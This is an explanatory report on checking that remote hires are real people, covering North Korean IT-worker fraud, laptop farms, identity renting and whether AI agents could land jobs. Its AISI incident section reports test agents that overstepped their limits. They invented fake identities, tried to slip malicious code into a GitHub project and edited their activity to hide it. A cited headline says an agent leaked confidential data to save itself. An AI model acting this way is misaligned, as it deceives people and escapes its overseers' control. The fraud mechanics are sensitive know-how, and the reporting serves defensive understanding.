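# Verifying that remote workers are human when AI agents can pass interviews

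## What does it mean to verify that a remote worker is human?

Verifying a remote worker means establishing, without meeting them, that the party an employer has hired is a real person, and the same person it believes it hired. In an office, colleagues could confirm most of this by seeing who came to work. Remote hiring removed that check, and fraud rings, including North Korean ones, have used stolen and rented identities to collect salaries. The worker may now also be an AI agent, meaning software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using a computer, accounts and tools. The person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task is its operator.

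Employers have begun to copy the identity checks that banks must run before opening an account, known as "know your customer" (KYC) checks. Their reasons are mostly practical. US law requires them to check each new hire's right to work, tax authorities expect wages to go to a real taxpayer, and a confidentiality agreement binds only a party able to enter into one. Employers also want someone to hold responsible if customer data leaks. That concern is separate from whether it should matter that a worker is human when the work is good.

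### One hire, from advertisement to payday

Suppose a company in Ohio advertises for a software engineer who can live anywhere in the United States. What does the company learn about the engineer, and when?

Andrew Losowsky, an editor at the newsroom The Markup, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of posting an engineering job, as he recounts in The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026). Some applicants shared phone numbers and email addresses with other applicants, and two different résumés came in under the same name, postal address and phone number. Many applicants explained why they wanted the job in the same four-sentence pattern, and one claimed to have built The Markup's own website. At this stage, Losowsky could check only whether the paperwork was consistent. This catches careless fraud, but a careful fraudster's application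 is as consistent as an honest engineer's. Machine-sounding prose alone also proved little, because The Markup allowed applicants to write with AI help.

*Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Daniel Chait, head of the hiring-software firm Greenhouse, as saying that only five in 100 applications reach an interview. In Greenhouse's survey of 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland, 41% of employers already used AI interviewers, so an applicant's first interview may involve no human on the employer's side. At the Ohio company, the manager still conducts two video interviews personally. The manager sees a face for the first time and learns that whoever is on the other end can answer questions about databases.

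The employer then makes an offer. A background check on the name and Social Security number the applicant gave comes back clean, but this doesn't show that the applicant is the person they belong to. A courier delivers a laptop to the address on the form, and the signature shows only that someone there accepted it.

US law first requires an employer to examine a worker's documents after hiring, when it records the worker's identity and right to work on Form I-9. The employee fills in the first part by the first day of work, and the employer completes the rest within three business days, according to guidance from E-Verify, the federal government's online service for checking new hires. By then the engineer may have had the company's source code for three days. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's *Optional Alternative 1 to the Physical Document Examination* (2023) allows employers enrolled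 in E-Verify to examine the documents by video. The engineer sends copies, then shows the same documents in a live call. The company enters the details into E-Verify, which compares them with Homeland Security and Social Security records. For a US passport and some other documents, E-Verify also returns the official photograph, which the employer compares with the one on the document. Whoever holds the call has to judge whether either photograph matches the face on screen. The legal standard is modest, requiring a document that "reasonably appears to be genuine" and to relate to the person presenting it.

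Once the worker starts, the company's evidence becomes logins, messages, finished code and a face in the Monday meeting. Two weeks in, the company pays the first wages into a bank account. The bank has run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the person who opened the account, but that person may not have written the code.

### Six questions

By payday the company would probably say that it had verified its engineer. What it has are partial answers to six different questions:

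1. Existence: does this legal identity exist?
2. Ownership: does it belong to the applicant?
3. Presence: is a living person there at this moment?
4. Continuity: is this the same person as last time?
5. Location: where is that person?
6. Authorship: who or what does the work?

Identity proofing is the process of establishing that a claimed legal identity exists and belongs to the person claiming it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), splits this process into steps. Validation confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate, and verification confirms that they belong to the applicant. The distinction matters because a retired teacher's Social Security number is still valid when someone else enters it.

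Proving that an identity document belongs to a worker does not prove that she is present at the interview. An engineer can prove on Monday that a driving licence is hers, and on Wednesday have a generated copy of her face take the interview in her place. Employers guard against this with a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. NIST's *Glossary* describes the method as measuring anatomy, or voluntary and involuntary reactions.

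Even if a living person appears at every interview, it may not be the same person each time. In what recruiters call proxy interviewing, one person gets through the early interview and someone else turns up for later rounds or does the job. *Proof of Life* (2026), from the recruitment firm LHH, describes a low-tech remedy in which a recruiter who already knows the candidate joins the calls and confirms that the same person has come back. Staff at the security company Pindrop had already marked an applicant, "Ivan X", as an AI impostor when they invited him to a second video interview to learn more. He looked like a different person at that interview. He then dropped the call and rejoined with a better fake face, according to *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates*, an article from the New York State Bar Association.

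After hiring someone, employers rely mostly on logins to check that the same person is still doing the work. A login is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Authentication, in NIST's sense, means proving possession and control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a security key, and workers can hand those over.

The same man can also appear on camera every morning while far from where his employer thinks he is. He can do this through a laptop farm, a home or office where someone keeps employers' laptops switched on so that a person elsewhere can control them. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reported on one that the security firm Nisos found when it infiltrated a fraud cell. The employer's records correctly place the laptop in the United States, but they don't show where the worker is.

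A remote engineer may work under her own name and show her own face while an AI agent writes every line of her code. Employers most want to know who or what does the work, but the usual procedures do least to establish this. Temoshok and colleagues start from the difficulty of associating "a set of activities with a single known individual", which is close to what an employer needs. But identity proofing happens at enrolment, and the work goes on for years. Their guidelines also restrict the words "subject" and "person" to natural persons. A proofing check can find that an applicant does not own the passport, but not that the rightful owner will have something else do the job.

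To an employer, a remote desk job is largely a stream of messages and files, which either a person or a program can produce. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents at office work, relies on this. It simulates a desk job at a fictional company, with mail, chat, a calendar and files, and had people do the job in the agent's place. The people got the same inbox, documents and deadlines as the agents, and the same judge graded what they did against the same checks.

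The six questions are also not cumulative. A man working under a false name may still write every line himself, in which case he fails the ownership question but passes the authorship one.

### Four cases

An assisted worker is a person who uses AI help. An AI tidies the résumé, suggests answers and drafts some of the code, but everything else about the applicant is true, so existence, ownership, presence, continuity and location all hold. Authorship is a matter of degree, and whether it fails depends on what the employer allows. Applicants can use AI extensively and still be open about it. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a service from Ashutosh Garg, the chief executive of the hiring-software firm Eightfold AI. Applicants upload their résumé and work samples, and a recruiter can question the resulting "digital twin" before meeting the person.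 Garg imagines recruiters sending their own agents to ask the questions. Presence doesn't fail when the employer knows it is talking to a twin, but it would fail if the same software took a live interview under the applicant's name with no label.

The masked worker is a person hidden behind an AI-generated face or voice. Fortune (2025) reported that a recruiter who suspected a face filter asked the candidate to wave a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt such filters. The candidate left the call at once, after about 30 seconds on camera. Ownership usually fails, since someone who borrows a face has generally borrowed the name too, though a person could disguise an accent and still be who they claim to be. As for presence, a living person is in the room, but the employer is not seeing them, so a good liveness check should reject the image. Continuity is hard to establish because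 several people can take turns behind one face. The claimed location is often false as well, but authorship may be fine.

Surveys tend to blur these two cases. In Greenhouse figures reported by HR Dive, 91% of US hiring managers had caught or suspected AI-driven misrepresentation by candidates. That total includes AI scripts during interviews (32%), which may only mean that a real worker relied too heavily on assistance, as well as fake voices or backgrounds (32%). Separately, 18% of managers had dealt with deepfakes. The 91% also includes managers who only suspected misrepresentation, so it should not be read as the share who have met fake people.

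Identity renting is harder to detect. A real person, the lender, is paid to let someone or something else work under their name, in this case an AI agent or its operator. The lender owns the passport, sits in front of the camera and comes back for the second interview, so existence, ownership, presence and continuity all pass without any forgery. The lender is also where they claim to be, but that is irrelevant because they aren't doing the work. Only authorship fails outright, and nothing in the Ohio company's process before the first day would have caught that.

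There is already a market for something close to this. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, found four adverts seeking a human to represent someone else's professional identity. The most explicit was for a native English speaker to discreetly handle every interview stage and the daily team messages, at $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours. The total of $1,800 is very little compared with an engineer's salary, yet a related advert from the same poster drew 72 applications. These adverts differ from true identity rental, in which people lend their own names, because the person hired lends a face and voice to another profile. It is also unclear from the adverts who or what would have done the job afterwards. They do suggest that people willing to take on such work are cheap to hire and easy to find.

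The last case is the unattended agent, an AI agent that gets and does the job with no person involved except the operator who started it. It has no legal identity, so its identity documents are stolen or invented, and ownership fails either way. Presence and authorship also fail, and continuity and location don't apply because there is no person to track or locate. A generated face can look the same every week, so face-matching software might report perfect continuity even though nobody is there. In theory, this is the easiest of the four cases to catch, because one sound test of presence is enough.

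| Question | Assisted worker | Masked worker | Rented identity | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Passes | Passes if stolen, fails if invented | Passes | Passes if stolen, fails if invented |
| Ownership | Passes | Usually fails | Passes | Fails |
| Presence | Passes | Person there, face false | Passes when the lender appears | Fails |
| Continuity | Passes | Uncertain | Passes for the lender | Fails: no person |
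| Location | Passes | Often fails | True of the lender only | Fails: no person |
| Authorship | Depends on the employer's rules | May pass | Fails | Fails |

### How a check goes wrong

Any of these checks can pass an impostor (a false acceptance) or turn away a genuine person (a false rejection). Remote interviews offer many chances for false rejection. As LHH points out, a frozen picture could be manipulated video or bad Wi-Fi, and a long pause could mean that the candidate is waiting for an AI's answer or just thinking. In the survey that Kitson reported, 89% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. That figure reflects what employers believe, so it doesn't give an error rate, and it comes from a company that sells AI interviews as the remedy.

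How much an alarm is worth depends on the base rate, the share of impostors among all those checked. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of impostors that the check catches and *f* for the share of genuine people it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) reports that 6% of 3,000 candidates admitted to interview impersonation. At that rate, 1,000 applicants would include 60 impostors. A hypothetical check that catches 90% of impostors and wrongly flags 5% of genuine applicants would flag 54 of the impostors and 47 of the 940 genuine applicants, so just over half of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of applicants were impostors, about 15% would be correct.

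The 6% figure is unreliable because it depends on people's own admissions, and an operator running an unattended agent is unlikely to fill in a candidate survey. Gartner also forecasts that one in four candidate profiles will be fake by 2028. At that base rate, about 86% of the same check's alarms would be correct, even if the check itself did not improve.

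## How has remote-hiring fraud worked, and how was it found?

The best-documented remote-hiring fraud is North Korea's. Sanctions keep its government from earning much foreign money legally, so it has thousands of trained programmers take remote jobs abroad under other people's names and send back their pay. The US Treasury put the proceeds at nearly $800 million for 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

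The North Koreans' employers were wrong about who and where they were, but these workers are real people, and many can do the job. Anyone trying to place an AI agent in a job would still need most of what these workers needed: a name that passes a background check, a face for the interview, a US address for the laptop and a bank account for the wages. Court records and undercover investigations show where people get these things and roughly what they pay.

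### From a stolen name to a salary

In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92. The two New Jersey men had helped overseas workers take jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. The group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans and brought in more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Kejia Wang managed the American side, supervising at least five helpers who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. He also went to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean.

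A worker first needs the identity of a real American. The Wang group stole identities, but others buy them. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who pleaded guilty in November 2025, sold stolen identities through a website and managed up to 871 of them, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ lauds series of gains against North Korean IT worker scheme*. Members of the cell that the security firm Nisos infiltrated paid brokers $20 to $200 per item, such as an identity package or an account. According to Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*, they then checked whether the Social Security number was valid and whether its owner had registered for the military draft. They also obtained driving licences through state websites, had Americans receive the cards, and altered the photograph on a digital copy to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test.

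The cell's 22 operatives then sent at least 166,893 job applications in roughly nine months, or about 28 a day each. They used résumé generators to fit applications to the adverts, and posed as one another's former employers when a company wanted references. Recorded Future, another security firm, found AI-generated profile photographs and customised ChatGPT assistants in the applications it tracked, according to ITPro. In an indictment the Justice Department announced in June 2025, prosecutors allege that a Serbian company hired one North Korean on the recommendation of another who already worked there.

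In some interviews, an American whom the cell called a "native" sat on camera while an operative supplied the technical answers remotely. In others, the operative took the call himself and read ChatGPT's answers from a transparent layer over the video window, so that he seemed to be looking at the interviewer, according to Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* (DPRK abbreviates North Korea's official name). Fortune (2025) reported that the security firm CrowdStrike thinks it very likely that the North Korean workers it follows use live face-swapping. That would allow one person to interview for the same job several times, with a different face each time.

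Once a company makes the hire, it sends out a laptop, so the scheme needs an accomplice in the United States to receive it. Matthew Knoot of Nashville received laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. Knoot logged on and installed remote desktop software. A North Korean in China then did the work while the companies saw a computer in Nashville, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. The Wang group also used keyboard-video-mouse (KVM) switches, which plug into a laptop much as a screen and keyboard would. Some models relay both over the internet, which leaves no remote-control program on the laptop for security software to find.

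The last step is moving the wages out of the country. The Wangs set up shell companies such as Hopana Tech LLC and Independent Lab LLC, which had no employees or operations, to make the overseas workers look as if they belonged to legitimate US businesses. Employers paid millions of dollars into these companies' accounts, and much of that money went to conspirators abroad. Accomplices in such schemes often forward the money to front companies in China or through cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025). In Knoot's case, most or all of the pay was reported to the tax authorities as income of the real Andrew M.

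The companies got some work for their money, but they also had to pay for the clean-up. Victims of Knoot's laptop farm spent more than $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid in wages. In the Wang case, the damage came to at least $3 million, and one overseas conspirator accessed export-controlled files at a California defence contractor.

### The price of a name

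Most of the Americans in the Wang and Knoot cases never knew that someone was working under their names. But three men in Georgia, Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to giving their identities to workers they knew were outside the United States. They also kept the employers' laptops at home and helped the workers through vetting, and Travis and Salazar took drug tests for them. This was identity renting, but to human workers rather than AI agents.

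The three people who lent their identities were paid little. Travis, an active-duty US Army soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, Salazar at least $4,500 and Phagnasay at least $3,450, according to the Justice Department. Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries over the three years of the scheme, so the three lenders' known payments came to under 5% of the total.

| Recipient | Service | Payment | Share of the salaries or revenue |
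|---|---|---|---|
| Travis | Own name, laptop hosting, drug test | At least $51,397 | About 4% |
| Salazar | Own name, laptop hosting, drug test | At least $4,500 | About 0.4% |
| Phagnasay | Own name, laptop hosting, help with vetting | At least $3,450 | About 0.3% |
| Knoot | Laptop hosting under a stolen name | $15,100 | About 6% |
| Erick Prince | Supplying workers through his company, laptop hosting | $89,000 | About 9% |
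| Six US helpers in the Wang case | Management, laptop hosting, shell companies | Nearly $700,000 | About 14% |
| "Natives" in the Nisos cell | Appearing as the employee | Half the salary | 50% |

The last row is probably so much higher because those people had to do more. Someone who lends a name and leaves a laptop plugged in gives up little time, while a native who fronts for the worker has to keep turning up as the employee. The figures are not strictly comparable, because prosecutors calculated what each defendant had received, while Nisos describes the split the cell offered. The same cell also offered $300 for a single drug test. An operator who used an AI agent instead of a paid programmer could pay even the higher rate, half the salary, and still make money, provided the agent can do the job.

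Nisos found that the cell approached Americans on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often targeting people in financial distress. But people who lend their identities don't always look desperate or suspicious to employers. John Kurrle, a 62-year-old Virginian who held a top secret security clearance, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to a fraud conspiracy. Prosecutors say he hosted the laptops and let foreigners apply for jobs under his identity and a third person's. The applications led to nine job offers, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026).

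The legal risk is large compared with most of these payments. Knoot and Prince each got 18 months in prison and had to forfeit their earnings.

### How investigators noticed

Amazon caught one remote worker because of a delay in his keystrokes. A staffing agency had hired him as a systems administrator, supposedly in Arizona, and Amazon had sent a laptop there. Security software on the laptop raised an alarm because his keystrokes took about 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of the expected few dozen, according to heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*. Amazon watched him for several days before removing him. The laptop was in the home of a woman who had connected it for him and passed on his wages.

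The delay was evidence that the laptop in Arizona was being controlled from far away, because each key press would then have to travel to Arizona before going on to Amazon in Seattle. It could not show who was typing, or whether a person was typing at all. An AI agent running on the laptop itself would not have caused the delay, while an honest worker with a bad connection might have. *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* (Underhill, 2025) describes how Amazon's investigators also traced the remote connection to China and compared the worker's résumé with those of known impostors. They noticed, too, that he misused "a" and "the".

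Neither account mentions AI. Both describe a person typing from far away while someone else looked after the laptop. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said the company found the worker only because it was already looking for North Koreans. Most employers are not looking, and the clues tend to be spread across the company. The security team may see an odd remote-access tool while the personnel department sees a reused phone number, as Axios pointed out, and neither may tell the other.

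Nisos, whose business is finding fraudulent remote workers, was watching for them when a supposed AI architect from Florida applied for a job there in June 2025. The résumé repeated phrases from the job advert and claimed experience with tools from before they existed. During the interviews, the candidate's eyes moved as if reading. In the second interview, the interviewers asked how "Hurricane George" had affected the candidate's home. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* reports that the candidate described minor rain and wind, although there had been no such recent storm. An AI tool had probably picked up the question and generated a plausible answer, which the candidate read out.

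Nisos, working with law enforcement, then pretended to hire the applicant and mailed out a laptop it had set up to spy on its user. The laptop's camera showed a closet full of other machines. About 20 of the roughly 40 devices on the network belonged to the laptop farm, and each controlled laptop represented an employee at a different company. Mascellino reported the infiltration in June 2026, after Nisos had spent months using the applicant as an unwitting source on the whole cell.

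The cell used AI to help write résumés and suggest answers in interviews, and its operatives practised their accents with specialised apps. People still went on camera, took the drug tests, kept the laptops running and were responsible for the work after hiring. Sometimes the operative who had passed the interview did the job. In other cases an operative did it with a native as the front, or paid an outside freelancer to do it.

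The cell got more than 21,000 interviews, according to TechRadar's *'These actors are no longer relying solely on traditional cybercrime'*, but only 76 job offers. Nisos reports that 0.35% of applications led to an offer, but 76 offers from 166,893 applications is only about 0.05%. The higher figure fits offers per interview. Roughly one application in eight led to an interview, and about one interview in 280 led to an offer. Employers turned these people down almost every time, though there is no way to know how often they suspected fraud and how often they just thought the candidate was weak.

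In *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, security researchers Eldritch and García describe how they set up a fake cryptocurrency start-up, Ballena Azul, and in 2026 hired three suspected North Korean developers. They met the developers' recruiter through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after he posted a comment looking for people to front for his team. Each developer did a video interview, and one kept glancing off-screen, apparently at a live translation.

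The researchers then asked for identity documents. One developer said he lived in Texas but sent a California driving licence, and the image file contained traces of Google's Gemini model, including the hidden watermark Google puts in AI-made pictures. Another sent what seemed to be an authentic photograph of someone else's licence, perhaps leaked from an earlier identity check. The AI forgery was easier to detect, because the only problem with the real photograph was that it showed a different person. A fourth candidate, who was not hired, said he could not provide photo ID until he had received his first month's salary.

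At work the three used virtual desktops that recorded nearly every click. They relied heavily on ChatGPT for code and for basic questions they could have asked colleagues, and they still struggled. One pasted a web address into a box meant for a cryptocurrency wallet. The operation used AI to forge a licence, translate conversation and write much of the software, but the developers attended the meetings and copied the results between windows themselves. One man apparently feigned illness to avoid speaking when the translation tool seemed to fail just before his turn. Eldritch and García ran no background checks and wanted these men to get in, so the episode is good evidence of how such workers operate, but not of how well a normal employer would stop them.

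### What changed in 2026

On 31 July 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published a joint warning from several governments, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The governments said North Korean workers were increasingly likely to use other people to open accounts, take interviews and meet clients in person. They also said the workers borrow bank accounts, whose owners keep part of each payment as a fee. The warning signs they listed include several accounts that share one identity document, unnaturally long working hours, and a contact who seems to be a different person at different times of day.

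In September federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department (2026) announced the searches and new indictments on 13 October. Otto (2026) reports in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that the indictments bring the number of people charged to 14. Prosecutors allege, but have not yet proved in court, that two Americans among them helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that the department did not answer when a reporter asked whether the arrests and the Texas searches were connected.

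A new FBI notice issued the same day may matter more to employers than the arrests. As companies check harder, the North Koreans are paying more people to help them. Americans now sell them a wider range of services, including appearing on camera, joining meetings, verifying identities and giving fingerprints. Freelancers in South Asia and West Africa send out applications or sit interviews. Increasingly, the North Korean who wins a job also passes the work to a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, for a fraction of the salary.

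In such an arrangement, one person may supply the employee's name, another may appear on camera and a third may write the code. The employer already has no contact with whoever does the work, so the middleman could replace the freelancer with an AI agent without changing the name, the face, the laptop or the bank account. A better test for fake faces wouldn't help much, because the face is real.

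In the passages Greig quotes, the FBI gave no figures for how common any of this is. The shift towards hired helpers fits what Nisos saw in 2025, so it is probably not just a reaction to the latest arrests.

### How many applicants are fake?

Endorsed, a San Francisco start-up that sells applicant screening, estimates that 47% of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States carried signs of North Korean fraud in the most recent quarter. Its figure was 11% for the third quarter of 2024 and 44% a year later. Gerut (2026) reported the 47% estimate in September in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*.

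A risk signal is a feature common in known fraud, such as a suspicious network connection, an inconsistent document or a work history that resembles fake ones. Endorsed combines signals from devices, networks, documents and behaviour, then marks an application as medium or high risk for a human to review. Nobody has confirmed that the people behind the 47% are impostors. Endorsed's co-founder, Kevin Fu, matches several of the biographical patterns because he grew up near Dallas, studied at the University of Texas at Austin and worked for a company that Microsoft owns. David Head, the chief executive, says even several such traits together should not make an applicant suspicious.

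How far the real rate could be from 47% depends on how many honest applications get flagged. Call the flagged share *s*. In the earlier notation (base rate *b*, catch rate *d*, false-flag rate *f*), *s* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*, which gives

*b* = (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a check catches 90% of fake applications and flags 47% of all applications. About 49% of applications are fake if the check wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, about 28% if it wrongly flags 30%, and about 4% if it wrongly flags 45%. Gerut's report doesn't give the share of fakes caught or the share of genuine applications wrongly flagged.

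The rise since 2024 is better evidence than the 47% itself. The check flagged only 11% of all applications then, so it can hardly have flagged more than 11% of the honest ones. If that error rate has not changed, at least 46% of applications would now be fake, under the same assumption about how many fakes the check catches. But in those two years Endorsed may have adjusted its rules or gained clients who attract more fraud. Honest applicants have also started using AI to match their résumés to job adverts, and some of them may now look like the Nisos candidate.

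Even if the 47% figure is accurate, it is a share of applications, not people. The operatives in the Nisos cell each sent about 7,600 applications in nine months. If an honest job-seeker sends 100 in the same period, half of all applications could be fake even though only slightly more than 1% of applicants are. An employer screening applications would still have to deal with the 50%. Neither percentage is the share of new hires who are fake, which is what a company would most like to know.

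Other counts have similar limits. Amazon says it has blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get hired since April 2024, and as of late 2025 it had found no North Korean workers among its direct employees. This could mean that its screening works or that it has missed some. CrowdStrike reported that the North Korean worker scheme doubled in volume in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but a security firm also sees more cases when more worried clients hire it. Court cases are the firmest evidence but the least complete. The Wang case involved more than three years of revenue, yet the total is under 1% of what the Treasury believes the scheme made in 2024 alone.

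Some of this fraud has no government behind it. Didenko's customers were overseas IT workers, only some of them North Korean, and proxy interviewing needs only a more skilled friend. North Texas e-News' *Before you hire 'Dave from Plano,' make sure he’s not actually ‘Dave’* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 US managers and company owners by the background-screening firm iprospectcheck, in which 29.3% said they had hired somebody who later appeared not to be the person they had interviewed. The firm sells identity checks, and the respondents were reporting a suspicion. The figure is also a share of respondents rather than of hires, so a manager who doubts one hire out of 200 counts as much as one who doubts several.

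## Could an AI agent get and keep a remote job today?

An AI agent working alone probably could not keep most remote jobs today, and a serious identity check might stop it from getting one. If a person lent it a face, a legal name and a bank account, it could probably hold some jobs for a while, particularly in software.

The North Korean schemes had people on camera and at the keyboard. The AI avatars that a recruiter met in 2026 had real applicants behind them, and the agents that have produced professional-quality work did so in tests. None of these is a confirmed case of an AI agent holding a payroll job unaided. An agent that succeeded might never be discovered, though, because the employer would see only an ordinary employee.

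### Sending applications

Applying is probably the easiest stage for an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling out online forms among the tedious tasks that the model of that name can take over. The vendor's claim covers forms in general, but most job applications are forms with a résumé attached. AI already writes many of those résumés, and résumé generators worked well enough for the Nisos cell.

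Anti-bot checks on some websites can still stop AI agents. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent called Cass and gave it email, social media and a payment card for about two weeks. When they asked it to buy 50 paperclips, it found a bargain but couldn't get past anti-bot checks, and it ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026). A job site with similar checks might stop an agent like Cass.

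An agent that can apply cheaply doesn't need to convince many employers. If each application has a probability *p* of ending in a job, and the outcomes are independent, then

chance of at least one job from *n* applications = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1%, 500 applications would give a 99.3% chance of at least one job, and five jobs on average. But 1% may be too high, since the Nisos cell needed about 2,200 applications for each offer, even with people attending the interviews. At that rate, 500 applications would give only about a 20% chance of an offer, and reaching 99% would take roughly 10,000. One of the cell's operatives, sending 28 a day, would need about a year to send that many, though software could presumably do it much faster.

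The bigger problem is the assumption that the outcomes are independent. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of having a flaw that every employer notices, such as a face that no camera check accepts, and otherwise succeeds with 2% of its applications. Its average success rate is still 1%, but its chance of getting a job from 500 applications drops from 99.3% to about 50%. Sending another 500 would hardly help. The agent's chances therefore depend heavily on whether it fails the same check at every employer, most likely the interview or the identity check.

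### The interview

Lana Kersanava, a recruiter in Sydney, interviewed three AI avatars in early 2026, each a realistic digital copy of the applicant's own face and voice. She told Semafor (*AI avatars enter the job interview*, 2026) that the picture looked very realistic but that something felt off from the start. Overly polished answers to question after question gave one candidate away, and she ended the interview after about five minutes and disqualified the candidate.

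All three applicants were non-native English speakers applying for English-speaking roles, and they seem to have used the avatars to make up for their English. They hadn't invented identities, so they most resemble the assisted worker, but they fail the presence question because they put software in the interview without telling the recruiter. That doesn't show whether they could have done the jobs.

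The Next Web's *Recruiters are using AI avatars to run interviews* treats the five minutes Kersanava needed to spot avatars as a sign that current ones don't fool attentive people. That is reasonable for the three she caught, but she can't count any she mistook for ordinary candidates, so three detections are little evidence of how often avatars get through. Polished answers are also a poor test on their own, since a nervous applicant who has rehearsed for a week may sound similar.

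Software may be easier to fool. Sami Makelainen and colleagues at a large telecommunications company connected an animated figure with a generated voice to a leading AI video-interview platform. Makelainen's *The looming AI arms race in hiring* reports that the platform did not detect that the candidate was artificial and scored it in line with human candidates. The vendors of such platforms also discouraged hiring managers from watching the recordings, so a person might never have seen the candidate.

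The experiment dates from around the time of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, and both AI candidates and AI interviewers have changed since. Its result also depends as much on the interviewer as on the candidate. Some platforms of the period would rate an applicant's English as "good" when the applicant had answered in German. A score from such a system is weak evidence that the digital human interviewed well, but the employer would have acted on it anyway. If an employer uses an AI interviewer today, an agent could reach the second round before any person has looked at it.

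Other figures on interviews mostly concern people who use AI. The Next Web cites an analysis of 19,368 live interviews between July 2025 and January 2026 in which 38.5% of candidates were flagged for AI-assisted behaviour. Most of them were presumably real people getting help with their answers. The Next Web also cites a finding by the security firm Palo Alto Networks that someone with no experience of image manipulation can build a fake candidate for a video interview in as little as 70 minutes. Someone still has to speak for the fake candidate during the interview.

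An agent would have to combine the face, the voice and the answers, then sustain all three through several interviews with engineers who can change the subject. The parts exist, so it is reasonable to infer that this would sometimes work, but nobody knows how often. In the "Hurricane George" case, a human candidate gave an AI's answers, and the answers failed because they described the effects of an invented hurricane.

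### The identity check

A legal identity is harder for an agent to get than a face. RepliBench, a set of tests published in April 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, measures skills an AI agent would need to copy itself and keep the copies running without human help. One of these is getting through KYC checks. The best models of the time could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but they struggled with the KYC checks. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is not a reliable guide to the limits of agents at the end of 2026.

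In July 2026 AISI discovered by accident that some of the AI agents in its tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its staff were testing the hacking ability of seven models, which had open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

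In the most serious case, which lasted 34.5 hours, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, where a human maintainer had to approve it. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several false online identities. One account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer still spotted the malicious code and rejected it, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

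The agent invented people while pursuing its assigned hacking task, though nobody had told it to. AISI found problems in ten of 122 test runs and counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, a configuration error had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed it towards forbidden ones. But similar behaviour also occurred when the task was set up correctly. Out-Law News quotes AISI as saying that it knew of no "real-world harm".

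The incident is most directly relevant to how employers check references. The agent's two accounts made each other look trustworthy, roughly as the North Korean operatives did when they posed as one another's former employers. One agent can pose as both the candidate and the referees, which could fool an employer that checks a candidate's history only through online profiles and emailed references.

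However, opening a GitHub account is much easier than proving a legal identity. None of the false accounts required showing a passport or matching a face to a photograph, so the incident is not evidence that an agent could pass a KYC check, although identity renting would remove that obstacle altogether. AISI had also removed safeguards that the commercial versions of these models have.

### Doing the work

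The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether agents can do work that people pay for. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects, most of which came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, any accompanying files and the work the professional delivered (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9 hours. The median cost was $200 and the mean was about $633.

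The agent gets the same brief and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators then compare the two and give the agent's version one of three scores:

1. It is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
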